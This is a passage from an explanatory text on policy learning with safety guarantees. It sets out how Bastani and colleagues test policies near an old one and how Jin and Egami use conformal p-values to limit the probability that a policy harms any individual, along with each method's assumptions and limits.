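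The most testable policy stays near the old one because the records are most informative there, not because the old policy is safe. If the old policy is seriously harmful, a small improvement that the developer can verify may still leave the harm far above an absolute limit. The calculation also assumes known benefits and variances, but Bastani and colleagues estimate them from training data, so errors in the estimates can lead to a worse policy. The final test remains valid because it uses outcomes that were not used in the search.

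### Limiting harm to individuals

A test of average harm can approve a treatment that helps 60 percent of people and harms the other 40 percent by the same amount. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, instead limit the probability that the policy gives someone a treatment that makes their outcome worse:

> Pr( the policy treats the person, and the treatment harms them ) ≤ α

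Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person either receives the treatment or doesn't. But if outcomes are either good or bad, anyone the treatment would harm has a bad outcome with it and a good outcome without it. Treated people with bad outcomes and untreated people with good outcomes therefore include every case of harm, along with many other cases. Jin and Egami use these two observable groups as stand-ins, choosing the one that gives the sharper indication of harm for each kind of case.

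A prediction model then scores how safe the treatment looks for a new person. The method compares this score with those of past participants whom the treatment might have harmed, and calculates a p-value that is small if few of them looked equally safe. The policy treats the person only if the p-value is at most α.

In a randomized experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the prediction model is poor. A poor model only makes the policy miss more people who would have benefited. By contrast, HC-RLHF's guarantee depends on the harm model because that model also defines harm. Jin and Egami applied their method to an experiment in which an AI system tried to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the method kept the rate of harm under control.

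The guarantee holds only if outcomes have two possible values and new people come from the same population as the participants. Without random assignment, it holds only approximately, and it requires a large sample and accurate estimates of either the treatment probabilities or the outcomes. The limit is a share of the whole population, not of the people treated. With α = 0.05, the policy may harm up to 50 of every 1,000 people on average, so if it treats only 100 of them, it could harm half of those it treats.
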